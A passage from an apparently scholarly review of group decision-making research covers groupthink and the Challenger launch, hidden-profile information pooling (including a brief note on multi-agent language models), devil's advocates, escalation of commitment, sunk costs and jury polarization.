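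Aldag and Fuller objected that any group converges as it nears a decision, so the rising ratio is weak evidence of groupthink. The coders also found no statements about how cohesive the group was. Other researchers who used the commission's report disagreed about what it showed. In 1991 Gregory Moorhead and colleagues found all eight symptoms. In 1995 Esser found five, all but invulnerability, morality and stereotypes. In 2002 Mark Maier looked at two symptoms and concluded that the launch was not a case of groupthink. The symptoms are too loosely defined to settle the question if careful readers of the same report cannot agree on which ones it contains.

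The sociologist Diane Vaughan used original records in the National Archives for a 1996 book that explains the Challenger launch decision differently, and she summarises her findings in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997). The decision followed a two-hour teleconference among 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida, who could not see one another. NASA's managers challenged the engineers aggressively, as the agency's procedures for testing a risk assessment required. This fits poorly with Janis's account of a small, friendly group that avoids argument and lacks a method.

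The engineers' case was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. Their charts set a limit of 53°F, but also included data suggesting the O-rings would hold at 30°F and recorded problems on the warmest launch, at 75°F. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. NASA's culture required quantitative evidence for any recommendation, so in practice the engineers now had to prove that the launch was dangerous, not just that its safety was unproven.

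Much of the decision had already been made over several years. When O-rings first came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. They based each later judgment on the previous one and gradually accepted more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. NASA could end up taking a risk it would once have refused without a large choice shift in any single meeting.

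The end of the teleconference most resembles groupthink. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer among themselves, and four managers reversed the engineers' recommendation. When NASA's managers asked whether anyone had anything more to say, nobody spoke. The silence created a false impression of agreement, as Janis would have predicted. But Vaughan attributes the silence to rank, to rules about who was entitled to speak, and to the three sites being unable to hear one another during the break. During that break, the senior decision-maker in Alabama was listing the people to call to stop the launch, and the engineers in Utah did not know. Her explanation fits the scattered participants better than Janis's, which depends on a close-knit group.

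### Cases chosen because they went wrong

Most of this evidence shares two weaknesses. Researchers usually picked decisions that had ended badly, and they knew the outcome when they looked for symptoms. Suppose 80 per cent of all cabinet meetings involve some pressure on dissenters. A researcher who studied only disasters would find such pressure in about 80 per cent of them and might take it for the cause. Aldag and Fuller also cite a 1986 experiment in which people inferred that a group had worked badly after learning that it had failed.

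Hindsight does not determine every judgment, since the decision to attempt the Iranian rescue was rated vigilant even though the rescue failed. Some of the evidence also predates the outcome. Schlesinger recorded his objections in a memorandum before the invasion but stayed silent in the meetings, although he explained that silence only later.

*Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) handles case selection better by comparing each of seven Fortune 500 leadership teams at a time of success and a time of failure. The failing teams resembled Janis's picture of groupthink, but other models distinguished success from failure better. The successful teams also had some supposed signs of groupthink, including cohesion, opinionated leaders and a readiness to take risks.

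Defenders of the theory reply that groupthink would be visible in detailed cases. Student volunteers with an hour to solve an invented problem have no shared past to protect, and their decisions have no serious consequences. Esser notes that controlled tests may have found little effect of cohesion because few of them created groups whose members felt they belonged together. Even Aldag and Fuller concede that student groups lack the continuing power relationships of real committees. Some case researchers have also guarded against selective reading of the evidence. In a study of Kent State University's decision to build on part of the site where National Guardsmen had confronted students in 1970, Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin required at least two examples of each symptom and used no example twice.

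The reply justifies using cases to discover how a group might go wrong, but it makes the theory too hard to disprove if any bad decision with a few of the symptoms counts as evidence for it. Janis himself wrote in 1989 that researchers must find nearly all the symptoms, along with the causes and the defects. Turner and Pratkanis found that studies rarely documented the whole pattern. They thought the evidence better fit a looser reading, in which the effects depend on the particular mix of causes in each situation. That version is easier to reconcile with history, but it is harder to refute and gives committees much less guidance on when to worry.

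## Laboratory tests of groupthink and of its proposed remedies

An experimenter can create the supposed causes of groupthink in some groups, leave them out of others, and compare the decisions. These tests avoid the main weakness of the historical cases, which is that the groups were chosen because they failed. Such tests are rare. Turner and Pratkanis counted roughly one empirical study of groupthink a year in the theory's first 25 years.

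### Directive leaders and cohesive groups

Matie Flowers published an early experiment in 1977. Teams of four students tried to solve the problems of a school short of money and facing a possible teachers' strike. Some teams were friends and others were strangers. Flowers had trained their leaders either to welcome every view or to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. According to Aldag and Fuller, teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

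In 1985 Carrie Leana compared groups of strangers with groups of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which employees a company should lay off. Groups with directive leaders again considered fewer solutions and tended to adopt the one their leader had announced early. Privately, though, their members agreed with it less, which looks like compliance rather than the shared belief that Janis described. Strangers kept more information to themselves than classmates did, the opposite of the predicted effect of cohesion.

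Callaway and Esser (1984) told some groups that their members were compatible and others that they were not, and instructed half the groups to consider the alternatives fully. Neither step affected the quality of decisions. The researchers then re-sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they felt. Moderately cohesive groups did best, and very cohesive groups that had not received the instructions tended to do worst. This pattern fits Janis's theory, but it appeared on only one of the two tasks, and re-sorting data after a failed test makes a chance pattern more likely.

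Mullen and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making*, combined the results of such experiments and found no overall effect of cohesion. But cohesive groups decided worse when they had directive leaders or were larger. Cohesion based on personal liking did more harm than cohesion based on commitment to the task or pride in the group. The analysis covered only nine laboratory studies, which is very few for separating the effects of so many conditions.

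Esser reviewed the laboratory evidence on each supposed cause in 1998.

| Supposed cause | Laboratory evidence |
|---|---|
| A leader who promotes a favoured option | Four studies support the theory, one is mixed |
| No methodical procedure | Three give some support, one found no effect |
| Insulation from outsiders | One study, with results in both directions |
| Stress or threat | Two studies give some support |
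| Cohesion | Two found no effect, one found the opposite, four are weak or mixed |

Of the factors tested, leadership has the strongest support, and later work supports this finding. In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Aldag and Fuller object that part of this is true almost by definition, because a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer of them. Fewer alternatives also don't always lead to a worse decision, and Flowers did not measure the quality of her teams' solutions.

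### Threats to a group's image

In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) suspected that earlier experimenters had created too little threat and too weak a sense of belonging. They divided 180 students into groups of three. Members of some groups wore name tags with a group name, such as Barracuda, and listed what they had in common, while members of the others listed their differences. The researchers also placed half the groups in front of a video camera and warned them that recordings of badly functioning groups would become training material for classes and companies. Each group then proposed a way to speed up a production line on which an ageing worker kept falling behind. Two raters scored the solutions from 1 to 7.

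| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Threat and cohesion each seemed to help on their own but to do harm together. Janis would predict the poor performance of cohesive groups under threat, but groupthink cannot explain why groups with neither threat nor cohesion did just as badly. The symptoms of groupthink did not appear together either. Members of cohesive groups were more confident in their solutions and thought them less risky (2.20 against 3.02 on a seven-point scale), yet they also felt more comfortable raising doubts. These are self-reports, and members may not realise when their group has talked itself into agreement.

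In a further experiment, all 41 groups were cohesive. Those under threat scored 2.17, and those without it scored 3.66. The researchers told a third set, which faced the same threat, that background music would probably spoil their performance. These groups scored 3.68. Because the music gave them an excuse for failing, Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is an effort to protect the group's image. *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion* (Turner and Pratkanis, 2014) again found poorer decisions among cohesive groups under threat, but all of this evidence comes from one research team.

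### One test of the whole model

Most experimenters had tested two or three of Janis's variables at a time. Park (2000) included all 24 in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*. Park videotaped 64 four-person groups, brought together for the experiment, and analysed what they said. The results confirmed two of the 23 relationships that Janis's model predicted.

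Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?*, adds that seven of the others were statistically significant in the wrong direction. If the variables were unrelated, about one of the 23 tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, but Park found nine. The conditions evidently affected the groups, but mostly not as Janis expected.

Park called Janis's predictions "only partially correct", which Aldag considers remarkably kind. Aldag and Fuller had already argued in 1993 that the evidence did not support the full groupthink model and that researchers should replace it with a broader model of group problem-solving. The model they proposed covers ordinary decisions and successes as well as fiascoes, and it drops loaded words such as "symptoms" and "victims", which encourage people to look for faults.

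Esser thought it too early to accept, revise or discard the theory. Experimenters had not agreed on how to create cohesion or measure the symptoms, so a failed prediction might reflect a bad measure. He also defended treating groupthink as a syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose without finding every symptom. But the symptoms of a syndrome should tend to occur together, and in Turner and colleagues' experiments most were barely correlated.

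In 2005, Robert Baron argued that groups routinely suppress dissent, exaggerate their agreement and disparage outsiders. In his view, this happens whenever members identify with the group, sense which view is becoming the norm and feel unsure of their own judgment. On this account, adding Janis's special conditions changes so little because the comparison groups already have the symptoms. But if nearly every group has them, they cannot explain why some groups fail disastrously and most do not.

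### Whether laboratory groups are too weak a test

Defenders of groupthink theory argue that student groups are too unlike real committees to test it. Turner and colleagues' results lend this some support, since a sharper threat and a clearer group identity produced bad decisions where milder versions had not. But a weak setting should only weaken the predicted effects, whereas Leana and Park found effects in the opposite direction.

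Experiments in richer settings also do not support giving cohesion a central role in groupthink. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports on 31 groups of male students in an elaborate simulation of a conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups that came to feel much more threatened solved problems less well, whether or not they had also become more cohesive. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when every member had the same evidence. When each member held different clues, groups that included acquaintances did best, because they pooled their clues while strangers only combined their opinions. Members of expert committees usually hold different information too.

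The defence is still a good answer to the claim that experiments have shown groupthink to be harmless in government. Aldag and Fuller noted in 1993 that no experimenter had yet tested real managers, politicians or military planners. But if laboratory experiments cannot test the theory, the evidence for it comes mainly from the historical cases.

### Facts that only one member knows

Research on how groups share information has produced much more consistent results. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups what psychologists now call a *hidden profile*, a problem in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option. The group can find the right one only by combining facts that members hold separately. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates the design with two candidates, A and B.

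| | Facts in favour of A | Facts in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| First member | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 |
| Second member | a1, a3 | b1, b2, b3 |
| Third member | a1, a4 | b1, b2, b3 |
| All three together | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 |

In a group choosing between candidates A and B, each member may know three points in favour of B but only two of the four in favour of A. Stasser and Titus found that groups chose the better candidate 83 per cent of the time when every member had all the facts, but that most groups chose wrongly when members each had only some of them.

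Shared facts are more likely to come up in discussion, even if nobody is trying to suppress anything. Suppose each member has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one member then has a 40 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a chance of 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. On average, the group will hear 2.4 points in favour of B and 2.0 in favour of A, so the discussion will seem to confirm everyone's first impression. The group will hear more points for A, on average, only if members mention more than about 63 per cent of what they know. The imbalance is worse in larger groups. With six members, a fact known to everyone would come up 95 per cent of the time, but a fact known to one member would still come up only 40 per cent of the time.

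Even if members shared all their facts, some groups would still reach the wrong answer, because people give more weight to facts that fit their initial preference.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Low stakes do not seem to be the reason. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers paid participants according to their choice and gave them all the same goals, but most groups still chose the inferior option. Teams that shared more information also performed better outside hidden profiles, as Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found across 72 studies and 4,795 groups in *Information Sharing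 and Team Performance*.

This can happen without cohesion, a threat or a domineering leader, but such a leader can make it worse. Esser points out that Flowers and Leana had both given each member some facts that the others lacked. When directive leaders cut discussion short, those facts were less likely to come up. The best-supported part of groupthink research may therefore be largely about how groups pool information.

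A hidden profile can lead to either kind of error. If the unshared facts are objections to a plan, the likely error is a false approval. If everyone knows the plan's faults but each specialist knows how to fix one of them, the likely error is a false rejection.

Groups of AI models also fail to pool information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks, some adapted from studies of people, after seeing language models consistently fail their first ones. *Consilience* (2026) warns that adding more models or more rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning. Models have no friendships or careers to protect, which suggests that groups can fail to pool information without that kind of social pressure. But the models learned from human writing and may have picked up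 human habits of discussion from it.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Janis recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favoured plan. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on this technique and found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports a test in which groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups with free discussion. The groups with devil's advocates also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong option. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, tried a related advocacy procedure and found that groups discussed more unshared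 facts but also more shared ones, so the unshared facts could remain outnumbered.

An appointed devil's advocate may be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than a devil's advocate did. The devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of further reasons for the view they already held, perhaps because they knew the advocate didn't mean the criticism. The researchers mainly measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions, so the results do not show how much better a committee's final decisions would be.

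Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured decisions in a 2006 experiment that gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did so more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate, so disagreement apparently helped by making the groups discuss the facts more thoroughly. Although a chair cannot order members to disagree sincerely, whoever appoints a committee can choose people who already differ.

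Turner and colleagues suspect that devil's advocates, outside experts and second meetings can all backfire if a group sees them as a further threat to its image, but they inferred this from their theory and did not test it. In *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, Turner and Pratkanis (1994) therefore recommend both reducing the pressure to protect the group's identity and encouraging intellectual conflict.

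### Accountability, silent leaders and private notes

In one of the few groupthink experiments to measure risk, students played prison administrators during a riot. Marceline Kroon and colleagues told some groups that they would have to answer for their decisions, individually or collectively. According to Esser, these groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and chose less risky options than groups that did not have to answer for theirs. In a second experiment, accountability made influence more equal among men but not among women. These results need not conflict with Turner and colleagues' finding that an excuse improves decisions, because having to explain a choice is different from expecting public ridicule as an example of a bad group.

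It is sensible to infer from the work of Flowers and Leana that the leader should speak last, but neither tested this directly. The directive leaders in their experiments both revealed their preferred solution and pushed for it, so the experiments cannot show how much changing only the order of speaking would help. Withholding the leader's preference may also do little good if everyone can guess it.

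Preparing alone before the meeting also has some support. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* summarises research in which people who tried to recall the relevant information beforehand were more likely to mention facts that only they knew. Telling groups that a problem has a definite answer may also help, although committees that must judge an uncertain risk can seldom do this honestly. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery, and those who believed they had enough evidence to solve it found the culprit more often than those who believed they could only make a judgment.

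Private estimates protect members from one another's influence, but reading them out before the discussion may do harm. Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees vote simultaneously, which hides preferences until the discussion is over but cannot supply facts that the discussion missed. In the example of the two candidates, private estimates would produce three votes for B. For the group to learn of a2, a3 and a4, members would also have to write down their reasons and read out the ones that nobody else had listed.

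## Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in groups

The groups in these experiments made one decision and never had to revisit it. Real committees often have to reconsider a project they approved when it is going badly. *Escalation of commitment* means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that nobody can get back.

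### Worth finishing but not worth starting

Suppose a company has spent £8 million developing a product and needs another £3 million to finish it. Success will bring in £10 million and failure nothing. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, finishing brings in £5 million on average for a further £3 million, so the company should go on. Starting the project would still have been foolish, because it cost £11 million in total for an average return of £5 million. If the chance drops to 20 per cent, finishing brings in only £2 million on average, and the company should stop. The £8 million should not affect the decision, because the company has lost it either way. Finishing pays if the chance of success exceeds 30 per cent, however much the company has already spent.

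A committee that continues with a 20 per cent chance of success to avoid wasting the £8 million already spent is accepting worse odds than it would for a new £3 million gamble. It may do so knowingly, or it may convince itself that the chance is 40 per cent.

Persistence can also be sensible when the odds look poor. A committee learns little from early losses if it expected them from the start. It may also be worth paying to keep an option open. Suppose that, with the chance of success at 20 per cent, a £200,000 test would show for certain whether the product will succeed. One time in five, the company would go on to spend £3 million and receive £10 million. That £7 million profit is worth £1.4 million on average, or £1.2 million after paying for the test. The company should run the test, but it should not finish the product without testing it first. An outsider who sees only that the committee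 is still spending cannot distinguish this from escalation.

### Responsibility for a failed investment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) had business students play the finance chief of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. They then saw results for the next five years, in which their chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two. Other students started with the results and learned that someone else had made the first choice.

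Students who had chosen a division themselves gave it 64.8 per cent of new funding after bad results but only 46.0 per cent after good ones. Those who had inherited the choice did not favour the failing division in this way. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people invest more to show that they were right the first time.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, object that the students did not have enough information to tell which division was the better investment, since a division in trouble might need the money more. Staw's result therefore showed that responsibility changed people's choices without showing that it made those choices worse.

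The result has also been hard to repeat. In the 1980s Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, and their participants gave the failing division only 46 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues changed the investment to advertising or product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, who had all made the first choice themselves. On average, they gave their original choice 54.1 per cent after bad results and about 55 per cent after good ones.

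Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, reused Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more into whichever division was doing well, whether or not they had made the first choice. However, the study left out a step in which Staw had asked the students who chose a division to explain their choice in writing. If people escalate to justify themselves, writing a justification may be part of what commits them. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

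Even when people who made the first choice invest more, responsibility may not be the reason. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, trace the difference to what people initially preferred. Those who chose a division presumably liked it better, while some of those who inherited it would have picked the other. For example, if people give 65 per cent of the money to a division they prefer and 45 per cent to one they don't, those who chose will average 65 per cent and those who inherited, with evenly split preferences, will average 55, even though nobody is defending a past decision.

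### The effect of money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied the effect of the spending itself. They asked students to imagine running an airline that could build a plane invisible to radar, just after a rival had begun selling one that was faster and far more economical.

| What the students read | Still to spend | Size of the whole project | Would spend it |
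|---|---|---|---|
| The company's plane is 90 per cent finished | $1 million | $10 million | 41 of 48 |
| An employee proposes a new plane | $1 million | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| An employee proposes a new plane | $10 million | $10 million | 10 of 60 |

Arkes and Blumer attribute the gap to the sunk cost, and suggest that people hate to appear wasteful. But only the students in the first row could get a $10 million plane for $1 million, so some of them may have wanted to continue because finishing was cheap. They also did not all regard the plane as hopeless. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average was 41 per cent among those with the nearly finished project and 34 per cent among those with the $1 million proposal.

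"The Psychology of Sunk Cost" (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports a field experiment in which buyers of season tickets for a university theatre were randomly charged the full price of $15 or given a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. All the buyers had the same plays ahead of them, so only the past payment can explain a real difference. But each group had fewer than 20 people, the differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test, and they disappeared over the last five plays.

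In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for an unambiguously better one. Neither low remaining costs nor new information could justify keeping the old lottery, yet 23 per cent kept it. About a third of this was due to the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own. However, Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in imaginary scenarios but did the reverse when making real choices in an experimental task.

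### Groups compared with individuals

In 1984 Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman adapted Staw's problem for groups. Like individuals, groups invested more in a failing division if they had chosen it themselves, and they escalated to about the same degree. *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* also found that groups escalate when they are responsible for the earlier investment.

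Whyte (1993), in *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, reported that groups escalated their commitment more often and more severely than individuals. This fits Whyte's earlier explanation of fiascoes, in which groups gamble to escape a loss. If most members of a committee privately want to continue a losing project, discussion should strengthen that preference through group polarization.

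Majority voting could make groups escalate more often than individuals even if no member changed their mind. About 85 per cent of Arkes and Blumer's students would have finished the plane. If five such people voted independently, a majority would finish it about 97 per cent of the time. About 17 per cent would have started a new plane, and a majority of five would do so only about 4 per cent of the time. Aggregation alone therefore widens the gap between continuing and starting from 68 percentage points to 93. Explaining why each group also commits more money would probably require polarization, or members with extreme views who give way less than the others.

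*Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* (Smith, Tindale and Steiner, 1998) reports that both individuals and groups honoured sunk costs, and that majorities who made this mistake had more influence than minorities who did not. In the lottery experiment at Bonn, however, a single member could sometimes talk a team out of a needless risk. Pointing out that the money is already gone seems to be less persuasive, perhaps because "we can't waste what we've spent" sounds prudent.

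In an interview with the consultancy Aubrey Daniels, the psychologist Donald Hantula described a further experiment with business students. Groups persisted longer than individuals, and it made no difference whether the members had worked together before. Groups escalated more when their decisions were further from what their members had wanted individually. This is partly arithmetic, because a group that moves a long way toward spending ends up both further from its members' first views and more heavily invested in the project. It could also mean that discussion pushed members toward escalating.

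If polarization or majority voting is the cause, groups should not always be worse than individuals at stopping. Białek's participants leaned toward the successful division, so groups of such people should abandon the failing one faster than individuals would. To test this, experimenters would need to compare groups that lean toward quitting with groups that lean toward persisting, and record each member's private view before and after discussion.

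### Optimism, and the other causes of escalation

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of escalation research, sorted the possible causes into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. Sunk costs, personal responsibility and being close to finishing were associated with more escalation, while information about other uses for the money was associated with less. According to Mark Keil and colleagues, the best explanation for escalation in software projects was that people had replaced the goal of making money with the goal of finishing.

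In 2018, most of the same team reviewed research on escalation in its wider context, including studies of entrepreneurs, government agencies and climbers on Everest. Sleesman writes that positivity recurred as a factor in all these settings. One of the studies concerned an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade.

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, show how optimism might do this. They gave business students and managers a case about a new valve for trucks. Some participants decided whether to launch it and were told that their careers would benefit if it succeeded. Others gave an anonymous opinion of its prospects to a boss, who decided. Two years later in the story, the valve had a production fault that nobody could correct, and the company would make more by selling the equipment than by carrying on. Unlike Staw's students,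 these participants had the figures to see which choice was better, but 68 of the 130 whose answers the researchers analysed kept the valve.

Participants who had started out more hopeful read the same bad news more favourably and gave less weight to whatever had disappointed them. Those who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' current beliefs about the valve. Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that escalation comes from outdated beliefs, not from involvement in the launch decision.

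Half of that conclusion is sound. Involvement isn't necessary for escalation, because people who had not made the first decision also escalated. But the estimated effect of involvement hardly shrank when the researchers allowed for beliefs. Involvement slightly more than doubled the odds of continuing with or without that adjustment, though the adjusted estimate was less precise. A committee therefore risks escalation both from members who voted for the project and from members who only heard the presentation that made it sound promising.

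### A nuclear plant and 132 banks

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a classic field case of escalation. The Long Island Lighting Company planned it in the 1960s at an estimated cost of about $75 million. By the time the company agreed to abandon the plant in 1989, it had spent more than $5 billion, and Shoreham had never operated commercially. In a 1993 study of the project, Jerry Ross and Staw argued that the reasons for continuing changed over time. In their view, the plant at first looked like a good investment, then managers had a decision to defend, and eventually the company's finances and identity depended on finishing. The company gave up only after New York State offered a settlement that let it recover much of the loss from its customers.

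Sunk costs may have influenced the plant's opponents too. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who, in 1981, described a plan to start building before protesters noticed. The executive reasoned that once there were "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", nobody in their right mind would stop the work.

But a company can overspend on this scale even if sunk costs don't influence its decisions. Suppose a finished plant would be worth $2 billion, and every year the engineers estimate that they need $1 billion more to finish it. Continuing looks right each year, but after five years the mistaken forecasts have led the company to spend $5 billion on a plant worth $2 billion. Shoreham's total cost therefore doesn't show how much of the waste came from reluctance to write off past spending and how much from repeatedly optimistic forecasts. Like Janis's fiascoes, Shoreham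 attracted researchers because it went so badly wrong.

In a 1997 paper, Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years instead of picking a case that was known to have ended in disaster. They looked at what happened to bad loans when senior executives left. Banks with more executive turnover went on to set aside more money for loan losses and to write off more bad loans. This is what one would expect if executives are slow to admit that their own loans have failed and their successors admit it more readily.

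However, new executives also have a motive to declare large losses at once, because their predecessors take the blame and their own later results look better. Wanting to look good might lead them to write off too much, just as it led the old executives to write off too little. Banks in trouble are also more likely to replace their managers, which makes cause and effect harder to separate, although following the banks over time helps. The study is good evidence that replacing executives changes the losses a bank reports, but weaker evidence that the new estimates are more accurate.

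### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

Teaching people about sunk costs does not seem to be enough to keep those costs from influencing their decisions. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend. One had cost $100, and the other, which they expected to enjoy more, had cost $50. About a third chose the more expensive trip. The share was the same among students who had just studied sunk costs in an economics course, even though their professor handed out the question in class.

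A committee can instead set a *stopping rule* when it approves a project, before its members have a past decision to defend. For instance, it might agree to withdraw a product that has not won a tenth of the market within two years. William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested this in a 1997 experiment with senior managers, using an earlier version of the valve case. All 20 academic experts who were shown the figures for the second decision chose to drop the product, but many of the managers kept it. Managers who had adopted a stopping rule at the launch persisted less, though some ignored the rule they had set for themselves. A rule may work better if somebody else enforces it, but a rigid rule can end a project that later information would have justified.

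Boulding and colleagues also reduced escalation somewhat by giving the second decision to someone who had not made the first. In a 2002 study of commercial lending, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley found that new decision-makers reduced escalation but did not end it. The policy also gave bank staff a reason not to downgrade a borrower, because a worse credit rating could bring closer monitoring or a new lender. In 2022 Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation and got mixed results.

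New decision-makers may take on their predecessor's commitment. Białek and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Christopher Olivola, in which people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if somebody else had put time and money into it. *Vicarious Entrapment* reports that new decision-makers who felt a psychological connection with their predecessor invested more in the predecessor's failing choice. A review panel made up of the original decision-makers' close colleagues may therefore offer less protection than its formal independence implies. Biyalogorsky and colleagues would go further and give the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project, which would exclude anyone who had read the original proposal and liked it.

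There is weaker evidence that organisations can reduce escalation by changing how they judge decision-makers. *Deescalation strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) found that people escalated less when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the study in 2021, following the original materials as closely as they could, and did not find the effect.

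*When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (Sleesman, 2018) recommends that people compare continuing with a specific alternative use of the money, instead of asking whether to continue or quit. This fits the meta-analysis, in which information about alternatives was associated with less escalation. Yet participants deciding whether to keep the failing valve had such an alternative, with a guaranteed price for the equipment, and more than half turned it down.

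## Juries, judicial panels and expert boards outside the laboratory

Jurors, judges, fund managers and company directors make decisions that affect other people, and many do so repeatedly. Research on such groups shows two patterns that appear to conflict. Some groups end up more extreme than their members were at first (*amplification*, as in group polarization), while others make less extreme choices than people who decide alone (*moderation*).

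### Mock juries and punitive damages

American civil courts can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, a punishment on top of compensation for the victim's loss. For *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) formed more than 500 mock juries from over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Each juror first judged a personal-injury case privately, rating from 0 to 8 how much punishment the defendant deserved and naming a sum in dollars. Juries of six then discussed the case and tried to agree on a rating and a sum.

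Juries usually gave more extreme punishment ratings than their median juror, severer when that juror wanted a severe punishment and milder when that juror wanted a mild one. But when juries were inclined to award damages, the dollar award was typically well above the median juror's figure. In 27 per cent of cases, it was at least as high as the highest sum any member had named beforehand.

Averaging might explain part of this increase. Suppose six jurors propose $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $250,000, but the average is just over $1 million, so a jury that awarded the average would give about four times its median even if no juror changed their mind. One juror cannot move the average nearly as far on a scale that stops at 8. But an average can never exceed the highest proposal, and equals it only if all the jurors proposed the same sum, so averaging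 cannot explain most of the awards in that 27 per cent.

Schkade and colleagues blame a *rhetorical asymmetry*, in which jurors who want a higher award have an easier case to argue than those who want a lower one. This fits persuasive arguments theory and means that the direction of a group's shift can depend on which side is easier to argue as well as on the initial lean. However, no defendant had to pay these awards, and real jurors hear far more evidence than the participants did.

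### Like-minded citizens in Colorado

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a smaller experiment on political opinions. The 63 participants came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in ten groups, each drawn from one city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

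The participants also gave their opinions anonymously, and in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers report that even these answers became more extreme and more alike. A wish to please the group in public cannot explain that. But the experiment had only ten groups, and the researchers had deliberately put like-minded people together. Nothing depended on the positions the groups tried to agree on for each issue, so the experiment is limited evidence about committees whose decisions have consequences.

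### Judges sitting alone and together

Eleanor Main and Thomas Walker looked for choice shifts among federal judges in research published in 1973. Trial judges who sat alone ruled in favour of civil liberties in about 30 per cent of the relevant cases, while three-judge courts did so in about 65 per cent. But the two kinds of court heard different cases. At the time, Congress required three-judge courts mainly for suits that sought to block a statute as unconstitutional. Those suits may have been stronger, so judges sitting alone might have decided them the same way.

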